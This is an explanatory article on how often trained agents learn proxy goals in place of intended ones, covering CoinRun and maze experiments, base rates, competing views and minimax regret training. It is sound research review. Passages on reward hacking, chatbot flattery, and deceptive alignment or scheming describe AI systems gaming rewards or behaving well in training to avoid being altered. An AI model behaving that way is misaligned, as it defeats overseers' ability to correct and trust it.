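# How often trained agents pursue the intended goal rather than a proxy

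## What intended goals, proxy goals and base rates are

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Agents play video games, steer robots and, in the case of recent language models, write and run code. Engineers usually train an agent rather than specify its behaviour line by line. The trained agent may then pursue the goal its designers intended, or a different goal that coincided with it during training. Researchers have documented both outcomes. How often each occurs matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a new agent, but readers of the same cases disagree about it.

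### How reward shapes behaviour

Most of the cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug without being shown the right movements. The robot receives positive reward for moving the mug closer to its proper place, such as the sink, and negative reward for breaking it.

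The agent's behaviour comes from its policy, usually a neural network, which assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. At the start these probabilities are close to arbitrary. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes REINFORCE, an early algorithm for improving them. The program runs a batch of episodes, each a complete attempt at the task, and adds up the reward in each one. It then changes the network to make actions from high-reward episodes more likely and those from low-reward episodes less likely, weighting each change by the episode's total reward, and repeats the process with a new batch.

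Only the situations, the actions and the rewards enter this calculation. Why the agent chose an action does not.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a simulated town. The designers want it to take each parcel to the address on the label, so they give it 1 point for leaving a parcel at that address and 0 for anything else. But every street in the town has exactly one blue door, and in training every parcel happens to be addressed to the blue door on its street.

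Delivering to the labelled address is the *intended goal*, which is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue. The reward may or may not capture the intended goal correctly, but in this example it does. Delivering to the blue door is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that earned similar reward in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. In training, a robot that reads labels and a robot that looks for blue make the same deliveries and earn the same points, so even millions of these deliveries would not show which goal a robot had learned.

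To tell whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal or the proxy, we need a *distinguishing situation*, in which the two lead to different behaviour. For example, suppose a parcel is addressed to number 12, which has a green door, and the blue door is at number 7. An agent that has learned to deliver to blue doors would take the parcel to number 7 instead of number 12.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal, which they call the true goal. Training in such a situation gives no signal against pursuing the proxy optimally, because an agent that does so already earns the maximum reward.

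A few distinguishing situations may not be enough either. Say that in 1 training street in 100, the parcel is addressed to a door that isn't blue. A robot that always picks blue still averages 0.99 points per delivery, out of a possible 1. Training is never perfect, and if it can end with any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can end with this one. In a new town where the addressed door isn't blue in 90 streets out of 100, the same robot averages 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the shortfall from the best score that training allows, some policy counts as near-optimal in training but pursues the proxy afterwards. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give its probability.

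So something besides the reward must determine which robot the company gets. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points to chance, such as in the random numbers from which the network starts, and to the inductive biases of the network and algorithm, meaning their tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. A patch of blue may be easier to learn from camera images than a printed address, but the address might be easier for a network that could already read before this training began.

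### Three different failures

An agent can behave badly in a new situation without having learned a proxy goal, so anyone counting proxy goals has to distinguish between several kinds of failure.

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. The blue-door robot, for example, crosses the road safely, climbs the steps and leaves the parcel at the wrong house. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known real case. The researchers trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same case to explain the term.

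In a *capability failure*, the agent fails because it can no longer act competently. For example, snow might cover the robot's camera, so that the robot circles a lamp post until its battery runs out. This failure doesn't show whether the robot was looking for labels or for blue.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world where an expert partner often showed the way. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent moved around obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the partner and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. One reason to treat the two failures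 separately is that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

*Reward hacking* differs in that the measure itself is flawed, and the agent scores well on it by unintended means. Some papers call this specification gaming. For example, if the designers had rewarded a doorstep photograph with the parcel in it, the robot might have learned to hold the parcel up to the camera and drive on. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case from a real robot-control task. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, but they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

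*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) writes the true reward as r\* and the proxy reward as r̂. In this notation, reward hacking means doing well by r̂ and poorly by r\*. A proxy goal is different from a proxy reward because the agent learns it rather than the designers writing it down, and the agent can learn one even when the designers wrote the reward correctly.

Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing goal misgeneralization from the effects of a flawed reward by checking the agent's score on its training reward. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores high on it, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly on it in a new situation because it is pursuing something else.

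The check requires a clear record of what training rewarded, and sometimes nobody has one. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps the raters had seen few harmful requests and the model had learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the reward was flawed. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. Definitions also differ, since Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By their definition, a town where every parcel goes to a blue door is itself a faulty specification. The narrower usage, in which only the reward can be correct or flawed,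 keeps goal misgeneralization distinct from faulty specification.

*Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when this goes against what users or developers want. An agent can hack a reward without reward-seeking. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on predicting what drives AI systems, distinguishes reward hacking from its possible motives, which include reward-seeking but also a loose collection of narrower habits that happened to be rewarded in training.

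### "Goal" as a description of behaviour

Researchers usually attribute goals to an agent based on its behaviour, without looking for a goal stored in the network. Shah and colleagues call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Under their definition, the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats a "motivation" as a model of an AI's inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions.

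In the training town, the delivery robot's behaviour is consistent with both goals, so its deliveries can't show which one it "really" has. Even a distinguishing situation rules out only the goals it was designed to separate. A robot that ignores the label and goes to the blue door might be going to the darkest door, or to the door most like those it saw in training. Langosco and colleagues name a plausible proxy for each of their experiments but grant that another might explain the behaviour too. They and Shah's group have proposed formal tests for when to attribute a goal at all.

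Such a description is useful for prediction. A town planner can use "It goes to blue doors" to predict what the robot will do on a street where nobody has tried it, but can't predict this from the robot's delivery record.

### What a base rate is for

A *base rate* is the share of cases in a defined group that have a given outcome. Here the outcome is pursuing a proxy goal, so the base rate is the number of agents that pursued a proxy divided by the total number of agents in the group, including those that did what their designers wanted. If 12 out of 40 delivery robots went for the blue door when label and colour conflicted, the base rate for that group is 30 per cent.

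People want a base rate because it can supply a *prior*, the probability given to each possible goal of an agent before anyone examines that agent's own behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows why the prior matters so much here. The rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the probability of the evidence under one divided by its probability under the other. A label-reading robot and a blue-seeking robot are equally likely to produce a perfect training record, so this ratio is 1, and seeing the record should not change anyone's odds between the two goals.

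Observing an agent where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour changes the probability that it is pursuing the proxy, but the result still depends on the initial estimate. Suppose a label-reader leaves the parcel at the labelled green door 95 times in 100, and a blue-seeker does so by accident 5 times in 100. After one correct delivery, an observer who began with a 30 per cent probability of the proxy should now hold about 2 per cent, while one who began with 80 per cent should hold about 17 per cent and might reasonably ask for more tests before deploying the robot.

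The test is easy to design in the blue door example because the proxy is already known. Designers of real systems often do not know what to vary. Shah and colleagues note that many features always stay fixed throughout training. They give the example of a scheduling assistant trained before a pandemic, which might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings where its user prefers. When nobody has thought of the relevant test, any estimate of which goal an agent has learned must rely mostly on the prior.

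Collections of cases do not provide a base rate by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, some of them welcome discoveries. Such lists can contribute to the numerator of a base rate, but they have no denominator. They are also open to *selection bias*, the distortion that occurs when some outcomes are more likely than others to be sought, noticed or published. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, invited other researchers to investigate how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. The longer paper on the same work suggests a measurement with a proper denominator, in which researchers would vary at test time the features that stay fixed in training and record what fraction of those features produce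 a proxy goal.

Any such fraction depends on which cases are counted. A *training set-up* is one combination of task, training data, reward, network and training algorithm. A *training run* produces one agent from a set-up, and runs of the same set-up differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Forty robots could therefore come from forty set-ups or from forty runs of one. Someone predicting a new case also chooses a *reference class*, the group of past cases whose rate they use. The delivery robot could be grouped with all agents that learned from reward, all that navigate by camera, or all trained in towns with one blue door per street, and the rates in those groups may differ widely.

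People disagree about what the evidence supports. Some think training usually produces agents that pursue proxies. Others think agents usually learn the intended goal if they are trained on sufficiently varied situations. A third group thinks a rate applies only to a stated training set-up, and that there is no general figure to find.

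## The view that trained agents usually learn the proxy

People who expect trained agents to pursue proxies usually begin by arguing that a task has one intended goal, but dozens of other goals might earn about the same reward in training, and some of them will probably be easier to learn. Researchers had set out this argument in full by 2019, and in 2022 Langosco and colleagues published the first explicit demonstrations of trained agents pursuing proxies.

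### Why a proxy might be easier to learn

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) concerns a particular kind of agent, a trained network that itself searches for actions that do well by some internal objective. The paper's name for such a network is a mesa-optimizer. Its base objective is what the training algorithm uses to score behaviour, and its mesa-objective is what the network pursues. In symbols:

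θ\* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the numbers that make up the network, π_θ for the policy they produce, and E for an average over situations. Training picks the θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that score only through the policy, as it did for the delivery robots that read labels or looked for blue.

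Hubinger and colleagues infer that when training can't separate the intended goal from many others, most mesa-optimizers that do well will be pursuing one of the others. In their hypothetical example, a cleaning robot that learned to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor would clean well in training but, given the chance, would scatter the dust back and sweep again. If it had instead learned to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, it might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Anything that reliably leads to a clean floor, or results from cleaning one, is a possible proxy, and a more complex environment has more of them.

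The number of proxies that fit the training data doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one. If 99 proxies fit the data as well as the intended goal does, and training is equally likely to produce any of the hundred goals, the intended goal has a 1 per cent chance. If training is instead 1,000 times likelier to produce the intended goal than any particular proxy, the chance is about 91 per cent. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that training favours proxies, or at least doesn't strongly favour the intended goal, and its proponents offer several.

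One reason to expect proxies is that Hubinger and colleagues think training favours goals with short descriptions. With so many proxies available, they expect that several will usually have a shorter description than the intended goal. Another reason is that pursuing a proxy takes less computation. An agent that cares directly about useful things doesn't have to work out, each time it acts, which of the things around it will help with the final objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution. People want food and company and dislike pain, and none of this requires them to think about their genes. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the odds of having children twenty years later.

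Hubinger and colleagues also expect a network to become competent at pursuing proxies before it starts pursuing the intended goal, if it ever does. Most training algorithms change a network in small steps, and each step has to improve performance given what the network can already do. A network needs some model of how its actions affect a proxy in order to pursue it. Pursuing the intended goal through the proxy also requires a model of how the proxy affects the goal. They call this argument informal and say that no complete theory of these factors exists.

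Langosco and colleagues add that a proxy may be denser than the intended goal, meaning that the agent encounters it more often and so has more to learn from. They cite Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when researchers train them on a proxy reward, so a proxy can help in training even if it fails later.

Designers could add training situations in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Hubinger and colleagues think this could work but may be very hard. For every goal that training would reach more easily than the intended one, the designers need a situation in which the two disagree. If the intended goal takes L bits to describe, there are about 2^L shorter descriptions, or roughly a million when L is 20. One situation can rule out many rival goals, so if each new situation eliminated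 half of those remaining, twenty would rule out about a million. The difficult rivals are those that agree with the intended goal in almost every situation the designers think to check.

Training may not distinguish between two goals even when the situation contains information that separates them. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent is rewarded for light. The delay before the reward shows that it comes from the lamp rather than the press. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so training that scores behaviour does not favour either one.

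### The experiments of 2022

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that carry over to new situations, and a proxy that the agent could learn. They consider both assumptions weak, since almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But they say that meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the proxy. That depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, so experiments are needed to find out.

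The researchers adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style video games in which a program generates each level. Procgen's designers built it to test generalization, and an agent can't do well on it by memorizing a few routes. The researchers changed one thing in each game and kept the rest of the variety. The agents saw only pixels. Unless stated otherwise, each agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

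In CoinRun, the game with the moved coin, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. The coin was usually at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the level. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it, though it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. It still avoided obstacles as well as before.

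The first maze experiment used a mouse and a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the researchers placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The mazes differed from level to level, so the mouse could not simply have memorised a sequence of turns. It had learned to navigate to the corner instead of to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the mouse still went to the corner even when they varied the cheese's position slightly within that part of the maze.

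In these two games the agent could rely on either an object or a position. In the second maze, position was not a clue because the training target, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at random locations. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

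In Keys and Chests, an idea from Matthew Barnett, the proxy of collecting keys was a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. The agent moved through a maze, picking up keys and spending one to open each chest. Only opening chests earned reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, which made half the keys useless, and fetching them delayed the reward. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying, and left the remaining chests unopened.

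The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because they gave less sparse feedback than chests and were still correlated with reward in training. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it against others, since every agent trained with scarce keys would have had reason to collect them all.

### The wall experiment

The CoinRun agent could have learned either to run to the right or to run to the wall, because in training the coin was beside a tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues designed a situation to distinguish these two proxies and found that two parts of the network had learned different things.

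The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization, which uses an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. These estimates are used during training to determine which of the actor's choices to reinforce. The actor and critic share most of the network that processes the image.

The researchers first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they analyzed which pixels most affected the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

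Then they made the end wall permeable. The agent kept running right and went through the wall every time it reached it (n = 114). In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor's behaviour followed the critic's estimates, the agent should have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through.

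The actor's behaviour is best described as moving right, while the critic gives the highest value to being at the wall. Neither has much to do with the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They point out that this kind of mismatch between actor and critic could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

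This is good evidence about what the CoinRun agent was doing, because the researchers considered a rival description and found a situation where the two implied different behavior. It also shows that looking inside a network for its "real" goal can mislead, since anyone who had examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop. The 114 cases are arrivals at a wall, so they measure how consistently the agent ran through it and don't add to the number of tasks in which researchers have found a proxy.

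Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that has stopped functioning. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through a test environment. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other as the output of a device, a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

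p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The weights η are prior probabilities over possible rewards R and possible devices d. By the paper's definition, goal misgeneralization has occurred if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable for a goal-directed agent than for a device. The test used a 20-by-20 grid and paths scripted to imitate each kind of behaviour. It gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route, that probability was about 0.07.

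The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers judged the Procgen agents by watching their behavior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the definition also lacks a formal threshold for low reward. Neither problem matters much for a mouse that walks past its cheese, but both would matter to anyone classifying hundreds of less obvious cases.

### Who holds the view now

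Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a strong version of this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, uses squirrels to explain it. A squirrel could in principle store nuts because it wanted descendants and understood that food would be scarce in winter. But that would take a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have had one. An instinct to hoard was much easier to evolve. The supplement makes the same claim about gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small adjustments: "It tends to grab whatever mechanisms are easiest to cause immediately-more-useful behavior". *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly predicts that AIs will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal in weird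 and specific ways".

The evolutionary analogy has critics. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, for example, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. The supplement's examples from present-day AI are also less clear than the squirrel example. It says that chatbots learned to flatter users instead of helping them, but adds that training often reinforced flattery. In that case the reward was flawed, and the example doesn't show that the chatbots would have learned a proxy from a correct reward. The same applies to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that uses "proxies" to mean the measures developers use in training, such as user ratings and software tests.

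*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, gives a more cautious version of this view. It describes a maze experiment in which the cheese was always somewhere in the top right area, and a small network learned to head for that area and only then look for the cheese. The goals "get the cheese" and "get the cheese if it is in the top right corner, otherwise avoid it" would have worked just as well in training, but the network learned neither. Kokotajlo attributes this to the network's inductive biases, which made one goal easier to learn than the others, and says that predicting which one is more art than science.

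Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, an imagined system that can do the work of a research engineer. They gave 50, 80 and 50 per cent to a category that combines proxies with goals like acquiring resources that are useful for almost anything. They gave 15, 30 and 40 per cent to the goals that its developers intended. An agent can have more than one prominent goal, so each person's figures needn't add up to 100. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe themselves as extremely uncertain.

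Kokotajlo also states the objection to the counting argument that seems to me most important. The intended goal would also have earned high reward in training, so the agent might learn that goal rather than a proxy.

 The answer has to come from inductive biases, and Kokotajlo allows that these might point against proxies.

Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on the 2019 paper, views current systems more favourably than the argument might suggest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, Hubinger describes most current large language models as "pretty well aligned". Hubinger's remaining worry is future training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20 to 25 per cent. Hubinger still considers it the most concerning route, but thinks developers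 have done too little of it to show what it produces. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic about existing models. It attributes their misbehaviour to drives and heuristics that did well in training, and mainly blames poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

### From these experiments to "usually"

Langosco and colleagues report that the proxy behaviour was consistent across multiple random seeds in each of their 2022 experiments. But these were repeated runs of a few set-ups, and the researchers had chosen training levels that would barely distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

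In CoinRun and the first maze, no training level separated the intended goal from the proxy. Keys and Chests barely separated the two, since an agent that collected every key lost little or nothing while keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues say that when training leaves the goal open in this way, misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the inductive biases happen to match what the designers intended.

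It also matters which goal the designers call intended. Suppose they had wanted the CoinRun agent to reach the end of the level, and had put a coin there only to mark the spot. Training would have been identical and would have produced the same agent, but that agent would count as having learned the intended goal. Because nothing in training distinguished the two goals, the experiment measures which one the network learns more easily. Unless intended goals are usually harder to learn than their proxies, the result isn't evidence that agents usually learn the proxy. Goals like "be honest" may well be harder to learn, but a game where the two goals are "get the coin" and "go right" can't establish that.

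The yellow-line maze is more ambiguous still. The agent had earned reward for reaching a yellow line, and the test maze didn't contain one. Langosco and colleagues call its choice of the yellow gem goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines. If they wanted yellow things, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time would be a success. That figure is also a share of choices, so it doesn't show how many newly trained agents would prefer colour. Other researchers later investigated that question by retraining agents on a simplified version of the maze.

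A simple calculation shows what is missing. Let q be the share of training set-ups that fail to separate the intended goal from some easy proxy. Let p be the chance of a proxy goal in those set-ups, and r the chance in the rest. The overall rate is then

qp + (1 − q)r

Suppose agents learn the proxy 90 per cent of the time when training fails to separate it from the intended goal, and 10 per cent of the time when training does separate them. If 80 per cent of set-ups fail to separate the goals, agents learn the proxy 74 per cent of the time overall. If only 10 per cent fail, the overall rate is 18 per cent. Experiments suggest that small networks that learn from pixels can have a high rate of learning the proxy when the goals aren't separated, but they cover only a handful of tasks, which the researchers picked to display the problem. They don't provide an estimate of how many set-ups fail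 to separate the goals. Holders of the view in effect claim that this share is large when they say that complex tasks are full of proxies, and they support the claim with general reasoning and the example of evolution.

Some set-ups fall between these two kinds, with only a share of training levels separating the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied that share in simpler grid-world versions of the cheese and keys tasks. With standard training, agents kept pursuing the proxy in the corner and keys tasks until about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, they stopped at about 1 per cent. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent greatly reduced pursuit of the proxy in CoinRun. Agents can therefore keep pursuing a proxy despite some contrary evidence in training, which strengthens the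 view, but the amount of evidence needed to stop them depends on the task.

The dish task also gives slight support to the idea that agents learn proxies first. When few training levels placed the cheese away from the dish, training for substantially longer made the agents a little more likely to go for the cheese. If that pattern is common, the rate of proxy goals will depend partly on when designers stop training.

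None of these experiments directly tests the 2019 argument about mesa-optimizers, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate a mesa-optimizer. An agent can run to the right without searching through plans or representing any objective, so the results don't establish whether networks that do search tend to learn short objectives or save computation by adopting proxies. There is also no established way yet to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues left that question to future work. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses it by training agents to pursue one object, or two in succession, and trying to predict from a few underlying variables which object they will pursue in new situations.

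Hubinger and colleagues accepted in 2019 that with enough training in sufficiently diverse environments, a network would plausibly have to represent the intended goal in full. But they argued that it could represent the goal as a fact about its situation without pursuing it. A network that had a lasting goal of its own, and expected training to alter it if it scored badly, might do what earned reward until it no longer expected to be altered. They call this deceptive alignment. Moving the coin would not reveal deceptive alignment in an agent that recognised the test. The agents of 2022 showed no sign of such behaviour, though, so the natural next experiment for them was to vary the coin's position during training.

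## The view that varied training usually yields the intended goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how many of their training levels had the coin in a random place, then tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 per cent of training levels helped a lot, and larger shares helped further.

One reading of this result is that agents learn a proxy mainly when training does not penalise it. If even a small penalty is usually enough to prevent this, the 2022 failures reflect how the researchers built their training levels, and designers who vary their levels sensibly should expect to get the intended goal.

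### Which kind of variety matters

Varied training works against a proxy only when it varies something the proxy depends on. The agents that ran past the coin had varied training, but it taught them only how to get through new levels.

The test levels were of the same kind as the 2 per cent, so these agents had some practice at what the researchers later tested. The experiment shows that a few examples are enough to learn from, but not that an agent will pursue the intended goal in situations unlike any in its training.

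A replication by Shah and colleagues shows that varied training can lead agents to learn the intended goal, at least in CoinRun. They used a different training algorithm and a network with a memory. When the coin stayed at the end of every training level, their agents also learned to run to the end. These agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they were collecting coins only by happening to run into them. But when the coins were spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, the agents learned to seek coins anywhere, even in the other 80 per cent, where they had never found one. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

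The result was weaker in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear during training. As the region grew, agents did better in tests where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Perhaps the results differ because pursuing the proxy hurts performance less in the maze than in CoinRun. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to any cheese in that part of the maze, so it wastes only a few steps. A CoinRun agent that jumps over the coin and stays against the end wall gets no reward. Neither experiment tests this explanation, and the two groups also used different networks and algorithms.

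### The argument from ordinary generalization

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, offer a more general reason to expect good results. They criticise an argument that future AIs will probably scheme, meaning that they will behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many possible goals would lead an AI to scheme and few would not.

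They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. One of their examples is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and almost every function that fits the 992 problems gets most of the others wrong. Trained networks still generalize to problems they have not seen.

Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to find such solutions. These networks did no better than chance on new data, while normal training reached 98.5 per cent in the same experiment. The bad networks usually lay close to the ones that normal training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that "Deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans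 want".

Belrose and Pope also question whether an agent must have one exact goal. A frog that snaps at flies could be aiming at flies or at small black dots, and evolution had no way to select one aim over the other. They think this hardly matters, because training only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. By this standard, a delivery robot that looks for blue doors is a failure only if it will work in towns where some parcels go to other doors.

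None of this is a claim that varied training usually yields the intended goal. Their probability of 0.1 per cent or less is for scheming that arises spontaneously. They leave open which patterns in an AI's training data will prevail in unfamiliar situations, where the pursuit of a proxy becomes visible. The addition example doesn't answer that question, because the new problems are of the same kind as the old ones. A CoinRun agent that only runs right would pass the equivalent test on new levels with the coin at the end.

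One commenter on the essay connects the argument to CoinRun, arguing that astronomically many strange policies would have fitted both the ordinary levels and the few with random coins, but the agents learned to seek coins, presumably because the strange policies are more complicated. Another replies that unwanted outcomes far outnumber wanted ones even when simpler outcomes are given more weight. A third point is that a CoinRun agent can't scheme, so its success with random coins is weak evidence about an AI that could.

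The researchers whose successful experiments support this view draw more cautious conclusions. Shah and colleagues, for example, recommend more varied training data but say that no combination of current techniques is a complete solution.

### How much variety is enough

The blue-door robot kept pursuing its proxy because too few training streets penalised doing so. The first of two main theorems by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers such cases. They call the share of distinguishing levels α in training and β after training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop with an average score up to ε below the best possible.

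Consider a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. Where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behaviour, it loses nothing. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1 point, and such levels make up only a share α of training. Its average score V therefore satisfies

V(proxy policy, training) ≥ V(best policy, training) − α

If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. Now suppose that pursuing the proxy costs more than C points in a distinguishing level. After training,

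V(proxy policy, deployment) < V(best policy, deployment) − βC

For the blue-door robot, α was 0.01 and β was 0.9.

The same arithmetic partly supports the view that varied training usually yields the intended goal. If training stops within ε of the best average score, and α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing, the agent's average loss in those levels can't exceed ε/α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.01, the limit is 1 point, which rules out nothing. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.1 points, which allows occasional lapses but rules out an agent that always pursues a low-scoring proxy. This holds regardless of what is easiest for the network to learn, provided that training gets that close to the best score. But it applies only to levels like the distinguishing ones in training.

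### Training on the worst cases

The second theorem is about minimax regret training, which chooses training levels differently. An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable score minus the agent's own score. Ordinary training in effect minimises average regret over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, a program called the adversary searches for the mix on which the current agent has the most regret, and the agent trains on that mix.

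An agent that pursues a proxy has low regret where the proxy works and high regret where it fails, so an adversary would soon keep sending the blue-door robot to green doors. The designers don't need to tell the adversary what the proxy is, or even suspect that there is one.

The proof is short. A policy that can observe which level it is in could, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix. No other mix can be worse, so, writing G for average regret and Λ for a mix of levels,

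G(policy, deployment) ≤ max over Λ of G(policy, Λ) ≤ ε

The share α of distinguishing levels in the designers' original mix no longer matters, as long as the adversary can find those levels.

Regret is a better criterion than low scores for choosing training levels. An adversary that selects levels only for low scores can choose mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low scores in the corner task, and for most training mixes about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

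The theorem makes two demanding assumptions. The adversary must have access to every kind of level the agent will meet later, and the reward must be correct in all of them, including rare ones the designers may not have thought of.

### What the thresholds were

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in their corner, dish and keys tasks, with α ranging from 1 level in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also scored each agent on the proxy goal. Agents that scored poorly on the intended goal still reached the corner or the dish, so their low scores were not due to a lack of capability.

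Ordinary training needed an α of about 10 per cent in the corner and keys tasks and 1 per cent in the dish task. Longer training only partly made up for a lack of variety. In the dish task, with α at 0.1 per cent, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

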